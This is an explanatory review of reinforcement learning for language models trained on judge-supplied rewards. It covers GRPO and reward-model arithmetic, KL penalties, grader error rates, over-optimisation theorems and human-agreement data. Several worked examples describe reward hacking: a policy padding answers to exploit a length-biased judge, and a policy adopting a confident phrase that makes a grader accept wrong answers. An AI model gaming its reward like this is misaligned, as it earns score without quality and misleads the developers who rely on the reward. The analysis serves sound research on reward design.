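# Reinforcement learning with weak, subjective or noisy rewards

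## How reinforcement learning works when a judge supplies the reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a system produces an output, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. For any prompt, the policy defines a probability distribution over responses, and training shifts probability from some responses to others.

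When a program can check a response, for example by running a test suite on code or comparing the answer to a sum with the known result, the reward is called verifiable. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that this works only where there is a ground truth to check against. A cover letter or a piece of medical advice has none. For such tasks the reward has to come from a judge, which can be people stating their preferences, a model that has learned to predict those preferences, or a language model that grades responses. The judge's score is a proxy reward, meaning that training raises the score in the hope that quality rises with it.

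### One training step

Suppose a tenant asks how to recover a deposit from a landlord who does not reply. A widely used algorithm for training on such a prompt is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy first writes a group of responses, four in this example; Shao and colleagues sampled 64 per question. The judge scores each one. The algorithm then converts each score r into an advantage, using the mean and the standard deviation of the group's scores:

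advantage = (r − mean) / std

Scores of 7, 6, 4 and 3 have a mean of 5. The squared differences from the mean add up to 10, so the variance is 10/4 = 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1.58.

| Response | Score | Score − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a plan with dates and a draft letter | 7 | +2 | +1.26 |
| B: the same plan without the letter | 6 | +1 | +0.63 |
| C: general advice to stay polite and keep records | 4 | −1 | −0.63 |
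| D: a false claim that the tenant has no legal remedy | 3 | −2 | −1.26 |

The last step changes the policy's parameters. *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook, describes the update as the direction in parameter space that makes a response more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the response was. GRPO uses the advantage as that number, so the update makes responses with a positive advantage (A and B) more likely and those with a negative advantage (C and D) less likely. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the probability of any token (a word or fragment of a word). Then the policy samples new responses, and the cycle repeats over thousands of prompts.

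The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second large model to estimate the expected reward, and compares each response's reward with that estimate. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory the second model would take up.

Because the formula standardises the scores, adding two points to every response would leave the advantages unchanged. The spread of the scores has no effect either. Scores of 5.2, 5.1, 4.9 and 4.8 yield the same advantages as those in the table, even if a difference of a tenth of a point means nothing. When all four scores are equal, the group contributes no learning signal from the reward, and implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate also depends on the size of the group and on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing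 the 10 by 3 instead of 4, as many statistics packages do, lowers A's advantage from 1.26 to 1.10.

### Reward models, LLM judges and rubrics

People cannot score every response in a training run, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements and train a reward model on them. The judgements are usually recorded as preference labels, which show which of two responses a person (or a model) judged better. The reward model learns from these labels to score any single response. It is normally a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into one number.

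The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula of 1952. It makes the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73 per cent. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a gap of three points gives about 95 per cent. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73 per cent because only the gap matters, so a reward model's scale has no natural zero. Shao and colleagues remark that GRPO suits such models because both rely on comparisons between responses to the same question.

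Training adjusts the reward model's scores until the formula fits the labels. For each pair, the loss is −log P(the preferred response wins). In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the preferred response is A and 1.31 if it is B. If it is B, training narrows or reverses the gap between the two scores. According to Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, OpenAI had people rank four to nine responses per prompt for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Each ranking gives 6 to 36 pairs.

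An LLM judge is a language model prompted or specially trained to grade responses in words or numbers. It may pick the better of two responses, score a single response, or score a response alongside a reference answer. A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before giving the score. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists known biases of LLM judges, including preferences for longer responses, for responses in a certain position in the prompt, and for their own output.

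A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula combines the marks into a reward. In HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations, physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. Separate marks are easier to inspect than a single overall grade, but *Autorubric* (2026) notes that rubric rewards are interpretable without being deterministically verifiable.

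### The KL penalty

A reward model has seen a limited range of responses, mostly ones that resemble what the policy wrote before training. Its scores are least trustworthy on text unlike anything in its data, and reinforcement learning can carry the policy to just such text. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for distance from the starting point:

objective = average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

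The reference is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence is the average of log(p/p_ref) over responses sampled from the current policy, where p is a response's current probability and p_ref is its probability under the reference. A response that has become 100 times as likely contributes log 100, about 4.6. The coefficient β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized.

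The RLHF Book shows that the policy maximising the penalised objective gives each response its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If one response scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β = 1 and about 148 when β = 0.2. A small β therefore lets even modest differences in score override the original model's probabilities, whether or not those differences reflect real differences in quality.

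The KL penalty ties the policy to its starting point. Shao and colleagues give the standard reason for it, which is to limit over-optimisation, the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls. They kept the penalty in their own training, with β set to 0.04. The RLHF Book reports that many developers later dropped it when they moved to verifiable rewards, where an exact check leaves less to exploit. Some have since dropped it for judged tasks too. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical, legal and financial rubrics with no effective KL penalty.

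### Weak, subjective and noisy rewards

A reward is weak when it carries little information per response. A score of 6 out of 10 for a 600-word essay doesn't show which paragraphs earned the points, and GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token, in good sentences and bad. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, describe this as a coarse credit signal with high variance. Verifiable rewards have the same problem, since a pass or fail on a long solution is a single bit. Preference labels also lose information because most developers discard the strength of a preference, so an overwhelming win and a narrow one are recorded identically.

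A reward is subjective when competent people disagree about what it should be. One experienced editor may prefer a spare opening to a short story and another a lush one, without either being wrong. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that preferences also shift with context and over time, and can be circular for complex choices. The Bradley–Terry formula reduces all of this to one number. If 60 of 100 readers prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap is log(60/40), or 0.41 points. The reward model would assign the same gap if every reader found A very slightly better but chose somewhat erratically. Training then pushes the policy towards A for everyone, including the 40 readers who preferred B.

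A reward is noisy when the same response can get different scores. An LLM judge that samples its words at random may score an answer 6 on one reading and 8 on the next, and a tired annotator may do the same.

Noise and disagreement look alike in a dataset, and researchers do not always distinguish them. Plesner and colleagues rank all human and automatic judges below an imaginary oracle that returns the true verdict on every criterion, and they treat disagreement between annotators as a sign that humans fall short of it. That suits a criterion such as whether a reply tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. But there is probably no true verdict for the two editors to approximate, and more careful labelling would not make them agree.

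The defects can also compound. Some judges give nearly every response a 3 out of 5. If all four responses in a group score 3, the model learns nothing from them. If the judge reads one carelessly and gives it a 4, the standard deviation is only 0.43, so the error produces the strongest signal in the group, an advantage of +1.73. That is more than the best response received in the tenant example.

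### Random and systematic error

The harm done by wrong scores depends more on their pattern than on their size. Random errors have no consistent direction, so they tend to cancel when averaged. If single readings of a response scatter around its proper score with a standard deviation of one point, the average of 16 independent readings has a standard deviation of a quarter of a point. Training seldom scores the same response twice, but it has a similar averaging effect because it pools many responses within and across updates. An error that favours a vague answer on one prompt can offset an error that favours a precise answer on another. Random error still slows learning, because it enlarges the standard deviation of the scores and shrinks the part of each advantage that reflects quality.

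Systematic error depends on a feature of the response, and averaging does not remove it. Suppose the judge favours length, and response C, the general advice about politeness and record-keeping, is three times as long as the others. The judge gives C an 8 instead of a 4, which raises the mean to 6 and the standard deviation to 1.87.

| Response | Advantage with accurate scores | Advantage with C's score biased |
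|---|---|---|
| A: plan and letter | +1.26 | +0.53 |
| B: plan only | +0.63 | 0 |
| C: long general advice | −0.63 | +1.07 |
| D: false claim | −1.26 | −1.60 |

The update now reinforces C most, A less than half as strongly as before, and B not at all, even though B's own score has not changed. On the next prompt the policy is a little more likely to write long general advice, the judge overrates it again, and the effect accumulates. If the policy eventually pads every response, each gets the same four extra points, which raise the group average by four and no longer favour any one response. The padding still persists, because a response without it would score below the average. Reward hacking is the general name for behaviour that earns proxy reward without the quality the reward was meant to capture.

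However, longer responses after training do not prove that the judge is biased. *OR Else* cites earlier work on Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO whose developers traced some growth in length to GRPO's optimisation objective.

A judge can be consistent and still make systematic errors. Developers commonly set an LLM judge's sampling temperature to zero, which reduces how much its scores for the same text vary. A reward model, in principle, gives a text the same score every time. If it misjudges a text, it therefore makes the same mistake each time, and a policy that samples enough responses can find such texts.

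### From human comparisons to rubrics

Shen and colleagues trace the method to Christiano and colleagues, who used human comparisons to train reinforcement-learning systems in 2017. Early applications were mostly control problems. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and Stiennon and colleagues (2020) applied reward models to continuing and summarising text. In 2022 InstructGPT established the three-stage recipe of imitation, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, and the release of ChatGPT made reinforcement learning from human feedback widely known. Attention then turned to tasks that a program can check. The developers of Tülu 3, an openly documented model, coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in autumn 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek popularised the approach with its R1 model. Reinforcement learning for R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.8 million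 for pretraining the underlying model. Progress was faster on checkable tasks than on others, and since 2025 researchers have tried to extend it to open-ended tasks. *RubricHub* (2026) names four rubric methods from 2025: RaR (Rubrics as Rewards), Rubicon, RuscaRL and OnlineRubrics.

### Stand-ins for true quality

To find out whether a judge's score has kept its meaning during training, a researcher needs something else to compare it with. The literature calls this the gold reward, although it too is a substitute for true quality. Studies have used the following:

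- A second reward model, usually larger, which the experimenters declare to be the truth. They can query it without limit and measure the gap exactly, but only the gap between two models.
- A reference panel of stronger judges that score the finished policy and never train it. Plesner and colleagues averaged three frontier models from different companies, which had been too expensive to use in training: one of them cost $133.20 per 1,000 graded responses, against $0.45 for one of the cheap training judges. Two human experts checked 50 of that model's verdicts and found no errors. The panel may still share biases with the training judge.
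- Known correct answers. Experimenters take a checkable task, corrupt the reward on purpose and count how many answers are really right. The measurement is sound, though the task is no longer a subjective one.
- Expert rubrics on prompts held back from training, which still need an LLM judge to apply them.
- Checkable tasks close to the one trained. The experimenters in *Autorubric* trained on rubric scores for following complex instructions, then tested the policy on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can verify.
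- Human evaluators who compare responses from before and after training. They come nearest to the people the model is for, at a high price per judgement, and they bring their own disagreements and weaknesses for length or polish.
- Signals from deployed products, such as user ratings, which reflect real use but mix satisfaction with quality.

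## What theory predicts about optimising an imperfect reward

Best-of-n selection is the simplest way to optimise against a judge, and it involves no training. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Both best-of-n and reinforcement learning make high-scoring responses more common in the output, but theorists often begin with best-of-n because a short calculation gives the resulting distribution.

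The usual formula for how far selection moves the output from the original policy is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence between best-of-n selection and sampling a single response can be derived from each response's percentile rank τ under the judge's scores, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random response is equally likely to have any rank, so its rank has density 1. The best of n responses ranks below τ only if all n do, which has probability τ^n, so its rank has density n·τ^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(n·τ^(n−1)) over selected responses. Since log τ averages −1/n over these responses, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for n = 100.

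Much of the literature treated log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of the best-of-n policy from the original policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact when each possible response is so improbable that the n samples almost never repeat, which is typical of long answers. If the original policy can give only two answers, each with probability 1/2, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large n is.

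### Independent errors of ordinary size

Suppose the quality of a policy's responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge's score is quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The table gives expected values for the selected response.

| n | KL (upper bound) | Quality, accurate judge | Score, noisy judge | Quality, noisy judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
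| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The noisy scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of 100 scores averages 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average half of a high score comes from quality and half from error. The selected response's quality is therefore 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for an accurate judge. Reaching 2.51 with the noisy judge takes about 3,000 responses.

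The score shows twice the true improvement in every row, but quality keeps rising. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. It assumes that quality has no upper limit, that quality and error are independent, and that both are light-tailed (extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast). Under these conditions, the quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Independent, light-tailed noise therefore makes optimisation less efficient, but it can't explain over-optimisation, in which quality falls while the score still rises.

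### Rare but very large errors

Expected quality can fall as more responses are sampled if a few of the judge's errors are enormous. Suppose the judge is perfectly accurate except that one response in 1,000, regardless of its quality, triggers a fault that adds between 50 and 150 points to its score. The highest-scoring of 10 responses has an expected quality of 1.5, and the highest-scoring of 100 has 2.3. With 1,000 responses, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one triggers the fault and wins because of it, so expected quality drops to 1.2. With 10,000 it is about 0.1, almost the same as for a response picked at random.

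Kwa and colleagues proved what happens in the limit when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential, as in financial returns. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of responses scoring above a threshold returns to the original average as the threshold rises, because an extreme score is then far more likely to come from an extreme error than from exceptional quality. The proof needs a slightly stronger condition than heavy tails.

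A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. Suppose the chance that a response scores above t is 1/t³, and a new policy raises the chance of a score above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. That adds at least 10 points to the average score, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only about 0.02. A policy that scores above a million once in 100,000 responses gains the same 10 points with a divergence of about 0.0003. Even higher and rarer scores can make the divergence as small as one likes. If scores are normally distributed, the same gain requires a larger divergence as the target score rises. So under heavy tails, some policies are almost indistinguishable from the original and no better in quality, yet have an enormous average score. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never find them.

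Kwa and colleagues also checked whether real reward models have heavy-tailed scores. They scored random token sequences and ordinary chat responses with two open reward models, and the distributions looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13 and a gain of less than 0.03 points. These results suggest that heavy tails are not the usual cause of over-optimisation, although they cover only two reward models and the search was incomplete. Heavy tails also cannot arise where the score has fixed limits, as with a rubric or a scale from 1 to 10.

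### Errors that depend on the response

Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and quality better explains the falls in quality in experiments with learned reward models. In their example, the judge is unbiased at every level of quality. It scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but its errors on middling ones, within one standard deviation of the mean, have a variance of 4. A score above 6 is then more than a million times as likely to come from a middling response with a large positive error as from a response that deserves it. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore returns average quality to its starting level, even though the errors are not heavy-tailed.

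A reward model's errors can also grow as the policy moves away from the kinds of responses the reward model was trained on. Let x measure how much more elaborate responses have become since training began, and suppose their true quality changes by 2x − x², which rises until x = 1 and then falls. Suppose also that the reward model was trained only on responses with x between 0 and 0.2, where the curve is almost straight, and learned the line 2x.

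| x | Score | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | −3 |

The reward model is almost perfect on data like its training data, so testing it on held-out pairs from the same source would not reveal a problem. But a policy that follows its score passes the best point at x = 1 and has lost all its gains by x = 2. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the general pattern, in which optimising a proxy can break its correlation with the true reward and leave the policy worse than when it started.

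The KL penalty suits this situation well, but choosing β is difficult because the score keeps rising in a straight line after quality peaks, so it can't be used to locate the peak.

### Qualities the reward leaves out

A reward can also be accurate in everything it measures but omit something that matters. If a rubric for medical advice has ten criteria for completeness and none for readability, a policy can gain reward by packing more facts into each sentence. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) cites a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that optimising a proxy that covers only some of the features that matter can drive true reward arbitrarily low. The result assumes that each feature has diminishing returns and that increasing one feature further requires giving up more and more of the others.

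Skalse and colleagues use the example of a cleaning robot to show that some omissions from a reward are harmless. The robot's owner values cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the reward covers the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen, it never gives a higher score to a cleaning plan the owner likes less, although it gives equal scores to some plans when the owner prefers one. If the reward covers only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would rather have those two rooms cleaned.

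"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a proxy hackable if there are two policies such that the proxy gives the first a higher expected reward and the true reward gives the second a higher one. Its main theorem concerns any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that action probabilities can vary a little in every direction. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same expected reward. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It applies to the set of all stochastic policies, and still applies when the set is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

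An example with one prompt and three possible responses shows why the condition is so strict.

| | Quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1 | 1 |
| Response B | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Response C | 0 | 0 |
| Policy that always writes B | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Policy that writes A 70% of the time and C 30% | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The judge ranks the three responses correctly but ranks the two policies in the wrong order. A language model chooses each response with some probability, so a policy's average score depends on the gaps between the judge's scores, and those gaps are wrong. The judge could be unhackable only if its scores differed from true quality at most in their zero point and unit.

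The same example also shows that hackability may matter little. The policy with the highest average score always writes A, which is the best response, so training that reached this policy would produce the best response. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. They also prove that any finite set of policies with more than one distinct behaviour has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Some infinite sets without an open subset also have such a proxy, while others do not. The policies that one neural network can represent may form an infinite set of this kind, because the number of possible texts vastly exceeds the number of parameters. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of safety for an imperfect reward, but it does not give the probability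 that a particular training run will go wrong.

### Graders that answer yes or no

For a grader that only accepts or rejects, as a judge does with a rubric criterion, the effect of random errors has a simple form. Let p be the probability that the policy's response is truly correct. FP is the probability that the grader accepts a wrong response, and FN the probability that it rejects a correct one. Correct responses earn a reward of 1 with probability 1 − FN, and wrong ones with probability FP, so

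expected reward = p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP = FP + (1 − FP − FN)·p

With a false-positive rate (FP) of 0.2 and a false-negative rate (FN) of 0.1, expected reward is 0.2 + 0.7p, where p is the share of correct responses. Raising p by ten percentage points raises the reward by only 0.07, but a policy can still increase its reward only by being right more often. The constant FP drops out when the algorithm subtracts the group average. The factor 1 − FP − FN, known as Youden's J, shrinks the signal but doesn't change its direction as long as FP + FN is below 1. At exactly 1 the grader is no better than chance, and above 1 training favours wrong answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that neither extra computing power nor a KL penalty can rescue a run in which J is zero or negative.

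GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not restore the signal lost to random grading errors, and the loss is largest on hard prompts, where the policy has most to learn. On a prompt that the policy gets right half the time, this grader reduces the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers from 2 to 1.4, assuming large groups. On a prompt that the policy gets right 5 per cent of the time, the gap falls from 4.6 to 1.7, and only 19 per cent of the accepted answers are correct.

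Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derived the same relation and used it to correct rewards. If the error rates are known, (r − FP)/(1 − FP − FN) equals the true verdict on average. But the formula only shifts and rescales the reward, so GRPO's standardisation cancels it. Cai and colleagues therefore had to apply their correction after that step.

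The derivation assumes that FP is the same for every wrong response and FN is the same for every correct one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, distinguishes errors that depend on a property of the response, which a policy can learn to trigger, from random errors, which it cannot. Suppose the grader accepts 80 per cent of wrong answers that open with a certain confident phrase and 5 per cent of other wrong answers, and rejects 10 per cent of correct ones.

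| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 30% |
| Wrong answers with the phrase | 10% | 100% |
| FP, averaged over wrong answers | 0.125 | 0.80 |
| 1 − FP − FN | 0.775 | 0.10 |
| Expected reward | 0.51 | 0.83 |

Reward has risen by more than half while accuracy has dropped by 20 points. FP + FN was below 1 throughout, so a check of the overall error rates would have passed the grader both times. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) warns that neither the overall error rate nor J reliably predicts how training will turn out when errors are systematic. The error rates can also change when the policy isn't exploiting the grader. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader working without reference answers that correctly rejected 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a strong model's.

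Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when accuracy falls under such a grader. They assumed that it never rejects a correct response and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. Let a be the share of responses the grader accepts, and h the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is a(1 − h), and its rate of change is

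(1 − h)·(rate of change of a) − a·(rate of change of h)

Training always raises a, the share of responses that are accepted, but the share that are correct falls whenever accepted errors increase by more than a does. If a goes from 0.6 to 0.8 while h, the share of accepted responses that are wrong, goes from 0.2 to 0.5, correct responses drop from 48 to 40 per cent. Accepted errors can reinforce themselves, because they contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses. But h can also shrink if the changes that make correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones also make them more likely relative to accepted errors.

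Moya and colleagues also proved that, without outside information about correctness, no analysis of the training record can reveal whether the grader is accepting wrong responses. The grader returns the same verdicts whether all the responses it accepts are correct or some are wrong. The prompts, responses, rewards and gradients therefore look the same in both cases, and any alarm based on them would go off equally often in each. This rules out relying on the reward curve alone, but a developer who reads the responses brings in outside information and may well notice the confident phrase.

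### How much improvement a set of comparisons can support

When a reward model learns from preference labels, the number of labels limits how much it can know. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, combined this limit with the limit from KL divergence. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the attainable gain in quality scales as

√min(log M, K)

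Their model contains a large stock of possible responses, whose qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the stock admissible. The comparisons involve pairs chosen without knowledge of the qualities or of the prompt to come. The policy sees the results and picks an admissible response. The precise upper bound on its average gain over the original policy is

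gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the KL limit, it uses a standard inequality that bounds how much an average can change between two distributions whose KL divergence is K. For normally distributed qualities, the inequality gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). In the first table, picking the best of 100 responses has a KL divergence of 3.62, so the gain can be at most 2.69 standard deviations. The accurate judge's gain of 2.51 is close to this limit.

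The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels contain no information about any other response, so its expected quality stays at the average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are admissible for a given prompt, and a policy can at best pick the best of them. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N), which gives the logarithm in the bound.

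Aouad and colleagues also proved that, for large budgets, a suitable design achieves a gain within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. The design takes about √(2M) responses, compares every pair, and uses the resulting ranking to select within the KL budget. Random labelling errors of the Bradley–Terry kind do not change the upper bound and reduce only the constant in the lower bound.

Improvement grows slowly with additional data because of the logarithm. If comparisons are the limiting factor, increasing them from 300,000 to 300 million raises log M from 12.6 to 19.5. The square root of the ratio is 1.24, so a thousandfold increase in labels gives about 24 per cent more improvement, ignoring the constant for prompt overlap. Another thousandfold increase would add 16 per cent. With p = 1/100, the first increase would add 34 per cent, from a lower starting point. The formula also implies that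 the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the data, since a larger budget cannot make up for missing labels.

The most questionable assumption is independence, which means that comparing two cover letters yields no information about a third. Real reward models are trained to generalise from shared features such as clarity or factual accuracy, and p represents this only crudely. A reward model that generalises well could therefore exceed the theorem's bound. The theorem also assumes labels free of systematic error, so it describes a favourable case in which the only problem is limited information. It doesn't predict how far quality falls once a policy goes past what the data support. The case for applying the formula to real systems therefore rests on the paper's simulations with up to 300,000 comparisons, where the predicted curve fitted well.

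### Accurate scores that barely vary

A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still be of little use in training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analysed the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores among responses that the current policy is likely to write. If those responses all get nearly the same score, the objective is almost flat and the gradient almost zero. They proved that the time needed to raise average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

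(reward variance)^(−1/3)

A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound holds for the true reward as well as for the score.

Accuracy, the usual measure in benchmarks of reward models, depends only on which response in a pair scores higher. A perfectly accurate reward model could therefore score the policy's likely responses 5.001, 5.002 and 5.003. Razin and colleagues showed that training with such a model can improve the policy arbitrarily slowly, while training with one that gets most pairs wrong but scores a single good response far above the rest can improve it quickly. They also showed that a reward model can give widely separated scores to the likely responses of one policy but not to those of another, so the best reward model depends on the policy. The proofs assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, and the comparisons between reward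 models also assume that every response has its own adjustable parameter.

They tested the argument on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with another reward model as the gold reward. A perfectly accurate reward model with artificially compressed scores improved the policy more slowly than several that ranked only about two-thirds of the policy's own response pairs correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the inaccurate models worked better than training on the gold reward. This advantage did not last, and with longer training on inaccurate models, gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Benchmark accuracy was also a poor guide because a reward model could be much less accurate on the policy's own responses. One trained only on responses from other sources ranked 76 per cent of pairs from those sources correctly but only 59 per cent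 of pairs written by the policy, and models of this type tended to cause reward hacking.

The argument is somewhat different for GRPO, which standardises the scores and so removes the effect of their spread. But standardising a compressed reward enlarges the noise by the same factor as the real differences between scores, so it helps only if the scores are nearly free of noise.

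## Measurements of human labels and automatic judges before training

Developers train reward models on human comparisons and usually test them on more human comparisons, so disagreement between people limits how accurate any automatic judge can appear. Suppose a share q of people prefer the more popular response in every pair. Two people picked at random then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², and a judge that always picks the more popular response agrees with a random person with probability q. If people agree with each other 75 per cent of the time, q is about 0.85, so even this judge matches only 85 per cent of individual labels. If they agree 56 per cent of the time, it matches 67 per cent.

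### How often people agree

OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT agreed in roughly three-quarters of comparisons. More recent agreement rates depend heavily on the task. For ordinary chat, *TaP* (2025) reports agreement close to 80 per cent on 300 prompts, with ties allowed. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

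Annotators can agree fairly often about creative writing. For *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three expert annotators judged 500 comparisons of stories, and any two of them agreed on the better story in 76.8 to 84.8 per cent of cases. Each comparison was between a story from a trained model and one from the model it started from, so many of the choices may have been easy. Some datasets deliberately exclude hard cases. WritingPreferenceBench, a collection of paired creative texts, keeps a pair only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point on a four-point scale, according to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026).

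Physicians don't agree more than other annotators. In *MedSonor* (2026), which compares medical language models that process audio, pairs of physicians gave the same verdict 59.6 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 46 to 74), based on only 18 shared comparisons. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) covers 29,511 cases in which physicians marked single rubric criteria instead of comparing responses. The physicians split on 22.5 per cent of these cases. Since 77 per cent of all marks were "met", two physicians marking at random at that rate would have agreed 65 per cent of the time.

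LLM judges often agree with the human majority at a higher rate than two people agree with each other. The judge in *STATe-of-Thoughts* agreed with the majority 72.0 per cent of the time. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of dialogue with dementia patients, an LLM judge matched the majority of three raters on 81.3 per cent of 400 pairs, although the raters' own agreement was only moderate. These comparisons favour the judge, because a majority vote averages out individual errors and is easier to predict than one person's choice. *STATe-of-Thoughts* also includes a fairer test, which removes one person from the pool and compares how well the judge and that person agree with the rest. The judge did at least as well as the person in 84.1 per cent of these tests.

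LLM annotators agree with each other even more often, over 90 per cent of the time in *TaP*, though shared biases could explain some of that agreement.

### Careless labels and real differences

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024, *Diverging Preferences*) studied why people disagree, using two datasets that kept every annotator's label. In MultiPref, four people judged each pair of chat responses and disagreed substantively on 39 per cent of pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people judged each pair and disagreed substantively on 24 per cent. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and classified the causes of disagreement. The table gives the main causes, and a pair could have several.

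| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Careless labelling is most plausible in the last row, where one annotator may have missed a mistake that another noticed, but both may also have seen it and weighed it differently. Most of the other disagreements are about what the reader wanted. The percentages are rough because the researchers classified small samples and agreed only moderately with each other about the causes.

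The HealthBench data point to missing information as a third source of disagreement. When a conversation lacked context or contained ambiguous wording, the odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Real medical ambiguity had no measurable effect (odds ratio 1.01). Developers could therefore remove some disagreement by writing more complete prompts, although missing information explained only about 3 per cent of the variation.

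Borgohain and Mariathas found little sign that a few bad annotators caused the disagreement. Consistent differences in leniency between physicians accounted for 2.4 per cent of the variation in marks, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria accounted for another 15.8 per cent. The remaining 81.8 per cent combines differences in how physicians judged particular cases with inconsistency, such as a physician marking the same case differently the next day. Asking the same physicians to mark the same cases twice would separate the two.

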